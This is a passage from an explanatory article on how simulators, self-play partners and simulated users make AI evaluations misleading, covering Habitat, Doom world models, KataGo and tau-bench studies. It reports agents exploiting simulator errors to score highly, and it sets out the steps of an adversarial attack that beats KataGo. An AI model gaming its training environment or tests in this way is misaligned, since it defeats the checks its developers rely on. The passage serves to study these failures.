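Agents trained with sliding also depended on it more. In simulated tests in many scanned buildings, the average path score of the three agents trained with sliding fell from 0.61 to 0.34 when the researchers turned it off, while the average for the other six fell from 0.63 to 0.46. The results on the real robot were less clear. The agent that used only a colour camera and trained with sliding had a real path score of 0.61, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for the two colour-camera agents trained without it, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which rely on sliding fail disastrously in the real world.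 These agents also differed in how much random error the simulator added to their movements during training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sliding. The study gives much stronger evidence that sliding made simulated scores misleading than that training with it always made the robot perform worse.

The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because they come from picking the best of several scores, the practice that inflates simulated results. Kadian and colleagues tested 22 settings, combining sliding on or off with eleven levels of movement error, and chose the one with the highest correlation for the same nine agents in the same room. That setting had no movement error, although real robots never move exactly as instructed, and the researchers suspect that their model of these errors was wrong. Turning sliding off is better justified, because the real robot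 visibly stops at walls. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), a follow-up study, kept sliding off for that reason.

Some newer simulators predict real results well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated scores and the results of 752 real robot attempts to pick up objects. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real attempts. A high correlation helps developers rank systems, but every simulated score could still be 20 points too high. The correlation also describes only the systems tested. New systems trained in the same simulator may learn to exploit errors that none of the earlier systems used.

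### Agents trained inside a learned game

Habitat's sliding rule was a deliberate choice by programmers, who could find it and remove it. Errors are harder to locate when the simulator is itself a neural network. Such a network, called a world model, learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action, and developers can then train an agent on its predictions instead of in the original environment. (They also use world models to evaluate finished systems.)

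Ha and Schmidhuber tried this in *World Models* (2018) with a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an agent passes if it averages more than 750 over 100 games. One network compressed each picture into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicted the next list from the previous ones and the player's action. The agent, a much smaller program, learned to play entirely inside the game these two networks generated.

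In early experiments, an agent trained in a version of Doom generated by neural networks found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from ever firing. This did not work in the actual game. The networks had learned from recorded play, and their predictions were wrong when the agent moved into situations unlike those in the recordings. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that agents could get the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time in a generated game and then do worse in the actual game than a player choosing moves at random. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, attributes the failure to the agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

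Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making the generated game less predictable. The second network assigned probabilities to possible next states, and a temperature setting controlled how widely the program sampled from them. At a low temperature, the game nearly always took the most likely course, so an agent could rely on the same error every time. At a higher temperature, a trick that worked once might fail the next time, and the agent did better by learning to dodge. The final agent passed the test in the actual game. However, raising the temperature did not correct the network's mistakes, and only testing in the actual game could show whether the temperature was high enough.

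A more direct remedy is to let the agent act in the real environment and retrain the world model on recordings of what happens. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as the usual way such errors disappear, because an agent that exploits an error collects data that reveal it. Where developers can't collect new data, they often train several world models and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, or penalise the agent for actions unlike those in the recordings. The penalty reduces exploitation but may also stop the agent from finding good strategies that aren't in the recordings.

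### How accurate a simulator has to be

The theoretical paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a sufficiently good simulator could rule out exploitation in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. It defines a simulator as exploitable if the simulator ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order to the real world.

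The main theorem applies when the available policies include every small variation around at least one policy, which is normal when an agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions. If the simulator's ranking of these policies differs from their ranking in the world, and neither ranking is a tie among all of them, at least one pair must be in the opposite order. For example, the simulator's errors cannot consist only of scoring unequal policies as equal. The theorem still holds if developers consider only policies close to the best one. But it doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether training will find it, and a reversal between two almost equally good policies may not matter.

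The paper therefore adds a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if the simulator prefers one policy by more than ε and the world prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what follows a single action, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. No reversal of this size can occur if the agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to it, is at most

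H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the simulator's probabilities are never wrong by more than one percentage point (δ = 0.01) and developers accept reversals worth up to one step's full reward (ε = 1), H is 11 steps. To extend H to 101 steps, developers would have to make the simulator a hundred times more accurate. No better guarantee is possible from ε and δ alone, although a particular simulator may be safe for much longer. The proofs cover environments with a finite number of states and actions.

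### Training a simulator against the policies that would exploit it

Developers usually train a world model to predict accurately on average. A model that is right 99 percent of the time can still be wrong about one event that an agent learns to bring about repeatedly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proposes training the simulator to limit the damage from its worst exploitable error rather than to maximize average accuracy.

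They describe this as a game between two players. The policy player looks for a policy π whose value in the simulator differs as much as possible from its value in the world. The model player adjusts the simulator to make that difference small. If M is the real world, M̂ is the simulator, and V is the total reward a policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less, the objective is

min over M̂, max over π, of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|.

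The quantity between the bars is the size of the simulator's bias for policy π, measured in reward. The game therefore minimises the largest bias for any policy. Errors that do not affect rewards do not count, so the simulator does not have to predict, for example, the static on a television in the background.

Nobody can try every policy in the real world, so Dann and colleagues use a search that a computer can carry out instead. A third network, the critic, learns to distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones and estimates how far apart they are. The policy player is an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that acts in the real environment, with this estimated error as its reward. It therefore goes where the simulator is most wrong, and the developers retrain the simulator on the data it collects there. In the warehouse, it would earn reward by braking on wet floors until the simulator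 predicted the longer stopping distance correctly.

For every policy under consideration, Dann and colleagues prove that the difference in value is at most

γ L κ (ε_model + ε_critic).

Here ε_model is the simulator's remaining error on the collected data, as measured by the critic, and ε_critic allows for errors the critic misses. The factor γ, which is below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. L measures how sharply a policy's expected reward can change when its situation changes slightly. L is large for a robot near the top of a staircase, where a few centimetres may separate a normal run from a fall, so the guarantee is weak there.

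The coverage constant, κ, is an upper bound on the ratio of how often a policy visits a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. If a policy spends half its time in a narrow passage that supplies one in a thousand data points, κ is at least 500. If the passage doesn't appear in the data at all, no finite κ exists and the guarantee fails. The policy player therefore has to collect data actively, and the method assumes that developers can gather data freely in the real environment while they train the simulator. A company can't easily send a car onto public roads to look for the manoeuvres its simulator predicts least accurately. Similarly, the warehouse robot couldn't encounter wet floors if the engineers collected all their data in a dry week.

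Dann and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the average of the players' choices approaches an equilibrium. The proof treats the simulator as a set of probabilities that can be averaged, but the weights of a neural network generally can't be averaged this way. In practice, the researchers also reward the policy player for doing the actual task. Without this reward, it might keep exploring how a robot tumbles after a fall, which is hard to predict but of little use. As a result, the simulator receives less correction for behaviour far from competent performance.

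In one experiment, they compared their method with ordinary training on five simulated machines, using initial data that contained few difficult events, such as hitting the ground or reaching a joint's limit. Prediction errors for these events fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the simplest machine, a pendulum, the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076, because the simulator got worse at predicting easy events as it got better at predicting difficult ones.

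They then trained new agents entirely inside the learned simulators. On four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, agents trained with the new method's simulators performed close to the best possible in the target environment. Agents failed on three of the four tasks when the simulator's data came from an agent that was only trying to do the task well, even though both methods had collected a million steps of data. The new method's final simulator was a second network, trained on the adversary's data with an ordinary prediction objective, so its advantage seems to come from where the adversary collected data.

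The "real environment" in these experiments was MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The results show that the method can reduce the gap between a learned simulator and a hand-built one, but they do not yet show that it works on a physical robot, where a million steps at one per second would take almost twelve days.

### Varying the simulator during training

Domain randomisation is a simpler and older defence. Developers change the simulator's settings at random from run to run instead of trying to find the correct value of each, so the system has to work across many values. A trick that needs one particular value will fail in most runs. Kadian and colleagues cite four-legged robots that other researchers trained this way and then ran successfully in the real world.

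Their own results offer some support for a related technique, adding random errors to an agent's movements during training. For each of three sensor types, they trained one agent with the full amount of error and one with half. The full-error agent did better on the real robot with all three sensor types, with path scores of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.44 against 0.59, 0.53 and 0.33. But they trained only one agent per condition, so some of this difference could be chance.

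Varying the simulated conditions protects only against conditions within the range used in training. Suppose the warehouse engineers train a new robot on simulated floors with friction coefficients between 0.5 and 0.9, and it learns to brake just early enough to avoid every collision. It needs 2.55 metres to stop on the most slippery of these floors, so it starts braking at that distance from an obstacle. On the real wet floor, where the coefficient is 0.4, it needs 3.19 metres and hits the obstacle at 2.2 metres per second, only a little slower than the original robot did.

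Varying one setting also gives little protection against errors in another. With the 0.2-second brake delay described earlier, the new robot needs 2.82 metres to stop on an ordinary dry floor and collides there as well. To prevent this, the engineers would have had to think of varying the delay too.

Training on a wider range of friction values is safer but might make the robot too slow to be useful. With friction as low as 0.3, it would need to start braking 4.25 metres from every obstacle, more than twice the distance it needs on a dry floor. Training for the best average result can also hide failures inside the range. If all friction values between 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely, a robot that starts braking at 3.19 metres collides in a sixth of its runs, but it may still get a higher average score than a more cautious robot if the scorer rewards speed enough. Robust control, an engineering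 approach, avoids this by optimising for the worst case in a given range, but someone still has to specify the range.

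## Agents tested only against copies of themselves

Engineers can vary a friction coefficient by drawing a new number for each run, but another driver or player is harder to vary because someone has to supply a different way of behaving. Developers often avoid this work by filling every role in the simulation with a copy of the agent they are training. The copies share all of that agent's habits, including ones nobody chose.

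### How self-play produces private conventions

In self-play, one learning program controls all the players. It begins with nearly random moves, plays many games with itself and becomes more likely to repeat moves that led to good scores. As the agent changes, its partner changes in the same way.

A small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share a reward of 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also decline to play, which earns 1 point if Alice does it and 0.5 if Bob does.

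Suppose that early in training, Alice happens to turn the light on slightly more often for cats. Bob then scores slightly better by guessing "cat" when the light is on, which rewards Alice more for turning it on for cats. After enough games, the light always means "cat" and the pair always gets 10 points. If another training run began with the opposite accident, the light would end up always meaning "dog", and the pair would also get 10 points.

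### The cross-play matrix

In cross-play, developers pair agents that they trained separately. They can arrange the scores in a matrix with one row and one column per agent. The diagonal contains the self-play scores, and the other cells contain the cross-play scores.

Three agents play the cat-and-dog game. X uses "on" to mean cat, Y uses it to mean dog, and Z always removes the wall. When Z plays as Bob and sees only a light, it declines to guess.

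| | Bob is X | Bob is Y | Bob is Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is X | 10 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Alice is Y | −10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Alice is Z | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agents average 8.33 points when paired with copies of themselves and −1.5 when paired with each other. Z ranks last in self-play, with 5 points against 10 each for X and Y. In cross-play Z ranks first, averaging 2.75 points over both roles, while X and Y each average −3.63. If a partner always guesses and shares Alice's convention with probability p, signalling earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) points. In self-play p is always 1, but with other partners signalling earns more than the 5 points for removing the wall only if p is above 0.75.

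Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a drop of this kind in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. Twelve agents trained by an advanced self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 with one another. In one bad pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint to mean that it should play the second.

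### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, changes the training. Developers tell the program which parts of the game it can relabel without changing the rules, such as the colours in Hanabi, and it relabels them at random for each player in every game. One player's red may be the other's blue, so the two cannot agree that red has a special meaning. Formally, the program looks for a policy π that maximises

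average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the policy's instructions for the two players, φ is a random relabelling and J is the expected score. In the cat-and-dog game, swapping "on" and "off" for one player half the time reduces the average score for signalling to zero. Removing the wall still earns 5, so the program learns to do that.

The table shows Hu and colleagues' Hanabi results. In the last two rows, the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, an extra task that encouraged them to rely on facts about the cards.

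| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good in self-play, where the scores differ by less than 0.2 points. Only cross-play separates them.

The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost by making too many mistakes in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent. The two agents were trained differently, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference.

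The self-play agent in this trial had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A developer who had seen that score would probably have expected the agent to score far more than 9.15 with people. Agents with the same code and network design can learn the same convention without training together, so cross-play between seeds may not reveal that an agent depends on that convention, while cross-play between more different agents would. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines this problem by testing how well coordination methods hold up when implementation details change.

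Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding these symmetries is computationally hard. They report competitive results from a method that doesn't need them, which trains a series of agents at the same time, each learning to play with the agent one level below. Relabelling colours also removes only the conventions that depend on particular colours. One Other-Play agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

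### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) had already compared partners of both kinds in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and try to serve as many soups as they can in 400 time steps. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens, some so narrow that the cooks easily collide and others that require the cooks to divide the work.

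Some agents learned by self-play. Others trained with one another in a population of three, while the program periodically replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best. A third group trained with a model of human play. The researchers recorded pairs of people in each kitchen, 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen, and trained a network on half of the recordings to imitate the players' moves. They used the other half to train a second model, which stood in for the human in simulated tests.

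The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the simulated human, often no better than a network that imitated people. Human mistakes explain only part of the drop, since an agent trained with the simulated human scored much higher. The agents trained with the first human model came closer to that level.

This simulated test is also partly circular, because both human models used the same kind of network and learned from recordings in the same pool. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training model was probably closer to the test model than to a real person. They therefore recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was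 statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and below 0.01 against the population agents) but smaller than in simulation. The researchers suspect that people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the simulated human could not do.

Some of those habits were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited for soup from it while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play and population agents expected everyone to move in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

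The comparison also depended on which runs were included. Carroll and colleagues left out 41, many because the participant watched the agent or got in its way instead of cooking. They think these people were trying to find out how the agent would fail. With the runs included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Leaving them out makes sense for measuring cooperation between willing partners, but a deployed agent would also meet unwilling ones.

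Carroll and colleagues could not completely rule out that the human model may have helped merely because it behaved more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population should also have added variety but did not help. However, three agents that learn together can settle on a shared convention just as one agent can.

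A human model can also leave out much of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared learned models with the original recordings in three of these kitchens, measuring the share of soups each player delivered and of onions each put in the pot. The models covered only part of the range of human play, so a method could do well with the models and badly with people who divided the work differently.

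### Partners held back for the test

Later researchers tried to create more varied partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes two methods that its own system builds on. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with many self-play agents started from different random seeds, including unfinished versions saved during training, so that it practices with both skilled and clumsy partners. CoMeDi adds agents that score badly in cross-play with the ones already collected, since a low score suggests that the new agent follows a different convention.

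Whatever partners an agent trains with, testers can reserve others for the test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents a set of tests that do this. Each test combines a "substrate" (the map, its objects and its physics) with a "background population" of other agents. Developers may train their agents in the substrate but never with the background population, and the agents can't keep learning during the test. The games have two to sixteen players. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the tests typically mix unfamiliar agents with agents from the population under test, as when a few newcomers join an established group.

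Because the substrate stays the same, the unfamiliar agents are the likely cause of any drop in score. But the test's designers choose the background population, which may not resemble the partners an agent will meet after release. If developers keep adjusting their agents to improve the same published scores, they start to select for success with that particular population.

### Language models as partners

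Developers usually don't train a language-model agent on the game it will play. They describe the rules in words, and the model chooses its moves based on its general training. Models from different companies learned from much of the same human text, so they might share conventions even if they have never played together.

Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small games, telling the models that their score would depend on play with independently developed partners. In the cat-and-dog game, pairs of different models still averaged well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that neither meaning of the light was inherently better, then chose "on" for cat as the usual convention. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" for dog as the natural convention and guessed wrong.

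Copies of the same model did not reliably communicate with each other either. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of trials when it played Alice. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5 percent and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, which gives Bob no information. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, almost always removed the wall in the original version. More reasoning or a newer model did not consistently help. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

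The researchers also asked models to write programs that could play both roles. These programs usually did better when paired with copies of themselves than with programs written separately, the same pattern as in traditional self-play. Some treated "on" as the first signal and matched it with "cat", which comes before "dog" alphabetically. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and matched "cat" with "off". Two programs that both sort alphabetically could still disagree if one used the German words, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

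As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues gave all the models a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The models then consistently removed the wall. When the models played all nine games with copies of themselves, the instruction reduced failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it made the models too cautious in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played. It also requires independent developers to adopt the same text in advance, which may be harder to arrange in practice than in an experiment.

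Evidence from Hanabi is more encouraging, though it is preliminary and comes from one combination of models. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports on teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini agent with one to four o4-mini agents. With copies of themselves, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, without the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw. A possible reason is that people have written a good deal about Hanabi strategy and presumably very little about which light means "cat". But shared advice does not always prevent failures. In a smaller version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues traced failures to a well-known convention that partners hint only at cards worth playing. The player receiving a hint assumed that the player giving it was following the convention, which was not the case.

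*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) studied one-move games between copies of the same model that knew they were copies and could not communicate. Most models did better than a game-theoretic benchmark in most kinds of two-player game, but results were much less reliable in team games. High scores in such a study show that a company can run several copies of its own agent together. They do not predict how the agent will do with another company's agent, because each model plays only copies of itself.

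### The attack on KataGo

Carroll and colleagues argued that self-play is safer in competitive games than in cooperative ones, because an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In their competitive example, the agent expects the strongest reply and chooses a move that guarantees 3 points. When the human blunders, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points because it assumes its partner will play well, but the human blunders and the agent gets 1. The argument assumes that the agent judges its own position correctly, which self-play does not guarantee in a complicated game.

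Go is such a game. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Before the match, he said that humans cannot beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

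In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a much weaker player that beat KataGo almost every time. The attacker trained against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers needed to run the program but not to see its weights. The attacker started by playing randomly against an early, weak version of KataGo. As it began to win, the researchers moved it on to stronger versions, then let KataGo search further ahead.

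The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked such passes and trained a second attacker, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The second attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against an unmodified KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to play well beyond human strength. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

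The attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily, because they notice the danger to the ring and because the attacker, trained only to exploit KataGo's mistakes, plays badly in general. KataGo's wins against strong players therefore did not show that it could beat weaker players who play differently. The attacker is a countermodel in the sense used earlier, because its existence was compatible with KataGo's whole record against strong opponents and KataGo loses to it.

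People can carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the method against several leading Go programs.

The 97.3 percent figure measures how KataGo does against this opponent, not how often it meets one. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in years of use by enthusiasts and professionals. If one opponent in 10,000 played this way, KataGo would lose only about one extra game in 10,000. Such opponents can quickly become more common once a method is public, especially if people can gain from using it.

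#### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the attack was already under way. The existing attacker soon won almost no games. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, the attacker won 47 percent of games at the same search depth as before.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested KataGo after more of this training in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* A new version of the ring attack won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network. It won 27 percent when KataGo searched sixteen times as much, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The developers then added examples of this attack to the training, but another version won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network even with the extra search. Tseng and colleagues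 also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

They next spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. This made attacks harder but did not eliminate them. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker won 42 percent of games against it at the greater search depth. A separately trained attacker won 81 percent when the program searched 512 positions per move and 4 percent when it searched 4,096.

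One suspected cause was KataGo's type of neural network, which might judge a group of stones from small neighbourhoods and miss the shape of the whole ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and an adapted attacker beat it in 78 percent of games. They now consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of reasoning gives the program little incentive to explore unusual positions.

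Training against any one known attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to produce many different attackers with less computation, or training with a varied population of opponents from the start. They did not test whether either would make a Go program secure.

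## Simulated users and patients compared with real people

Developers usually test a customer-service agent with a second language model playing the customer. That model was trained on much of the same text as the agent and follows a script that the test's designers wrote, so it may share the agent's habits and reflect the designers' expectations. In 2026, three research groups reported how well such simulated users match people given the same tasks.

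### How τ-bench simulates a customer

In a τ-bench conversation, the model playing the customer receives a written instruction that the agent never sees, such as the one about Mei Davis's water bottle. The agent has the shop's policy and, in the retail tasks, 15 tools. Seven change the records, for example by cancelling an order. The others look up records, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human. The customer sees only the agent's messages, not its use of the tools.

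The agent can take up to 30 actions, each either a tool call or a message. After each message, the test program gets a reply from the model simulating the customer. The conversation ends when that model writes a stop signal, and the scorer then checks the final database and the agent's messages.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer signals the end of the conversation only when its goal is satisfied. Real customers can give up at any point, and a test in which simulated customers never do so can't measure how many customers an agent would lose.

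Researchers can check the simulated customer by replacing it with a person who reads the same instruction and types the messages. The agent, the tools and the scorer stay the same.

### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, compared the behaviour and ratings of 31 language models acting as customers with those of 451 US residents. The researchers recruited the residents online in three separate groups, and each group covered all 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, and participants rated it in a survey after each conversation. The researchers then ran the tasks with the language models as the customer.

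They combined the results in a User-Sim Index (USI) from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6.

D1 to D4 describe behaviour, and each averages several measures, such as the percentage of messages that contain a polite word. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H), which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o used a polite word in 49.0 percent of its messages and people did in 15.3 percent, which gives a score of about 48.

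The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference, across those levels, between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. Eval measures how closely a model's survey answers match the participants' answers.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The researchers compared the groups of people with one another in the same way and got an index of 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

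The table gives examples of the four behavioural differences. The percentages are shares of the customer's messages.

| Behaviour | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information (D2) | Names of accounts, order numbers and similar, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification (D3) | Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
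| Clarification (D3) | Expresses certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
| Reaction to errors (D4) | Proposes a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one retail task, a person returning an air purifier answered a request for details with only a name and postcode, and needed eight messages to finish. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and needed three. In an airline task where the agent kept finding the wrong booking, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else for the agent to do. The measure of reactions to errors is rough, because the researchers counted such phrases in all messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

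#### The "easy mode"

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, with a success rate as high as 77.8 percent. The researchers call this an "easy mode". A plausible explanation is that the simulated customers volunteer details and stay cooperative after a mistake, so the agent has less work to do to find out what they want or calm them down. But the experiment didn't isolate which behaviour raised the success rate.

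Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people produced success rates below 63.6 percent. The Carnegie Mellon researchers don't take this as a sign of realism, because these models mostly scored low on the index and had trouble following the task instructions. One sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Simulators that resembled people more closely also did not always predict the agent's success with people more accurately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes, at 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 percentage points, the same as between groups of people. The error was 11.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index. A developer who mainly wants to forecast success rates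 should therefore check the calibration error separately.

The participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's scorer. They considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the scorer failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it passed. Some of that 33 percent were probably correct refusals, where the shop's policy didn't allow what the customer wanted. Participants may also have missed mistakes in the records. Language models could not replace the participants as raters. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale spanning only two points.

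The participants were playing a role, lived in one country and used only one agent. The researchers discarded conversations that a GPT-5 judge classified as careless. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The results therefore exclude careless participants and some careful ones, much as Carroll and colleagues excluded uncooperative Overcooked players. Some real customers are careless, and the agent might succeed less often with them.

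### Changing only the simulator

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two companies test their agents with different simulators, a difference of up to nine points may therefore come entirely from the simulators.

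To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers ran the tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then sorted them into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They chose three tasks from each level, 18 in all. They then recruited nine groups of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, most with about 40 members, and each person completed four tasks with the GPT-4o agent. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, but it was released before τ-bench, so it could not have learned the tasks in training.

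The agent succeeded in 45.2 percent of conversations with US participants. Its simulated average was 50.0 percent on the same 18 tasks, which is the fairer comparison than its 67.8 percent average on all 115. The gap on the 18 tasks is less than 5 points only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The calibration error, which is calculated without this cancellation, was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0 percent of people. On the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8 percent.

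So simulated customers don't always overstate an agent's success rate. However, chance probably explains part of the result for the hardest tasks, because Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to select tasks and to estimate their success rates. A task that the agent solves 20 percent of the time has a 33 percent chance of producing no success in five runs. Its simulated success rate would then be recorded as zero, and the agent would appear to do better with real people even if the simulator were perfect. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 21-point error on the moderately difficult tasks, although each level contains only three tasks.

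Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than simulated ones. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 48.9 percent of the simulated failures to the agent alone and 40.0 percent to the customer. With people, they attributed 24.5 percent to the agent and 62.2 percent to the customer, who might have misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. Developers who study simulated failures may therefore focus on how the agent uses its tools and overlook its inability to help a confused customer. But some of this confusion may come from the experiment, since participants worked from an instruction sheet, which real customers don't need to know what they want.

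#### Dialect and country

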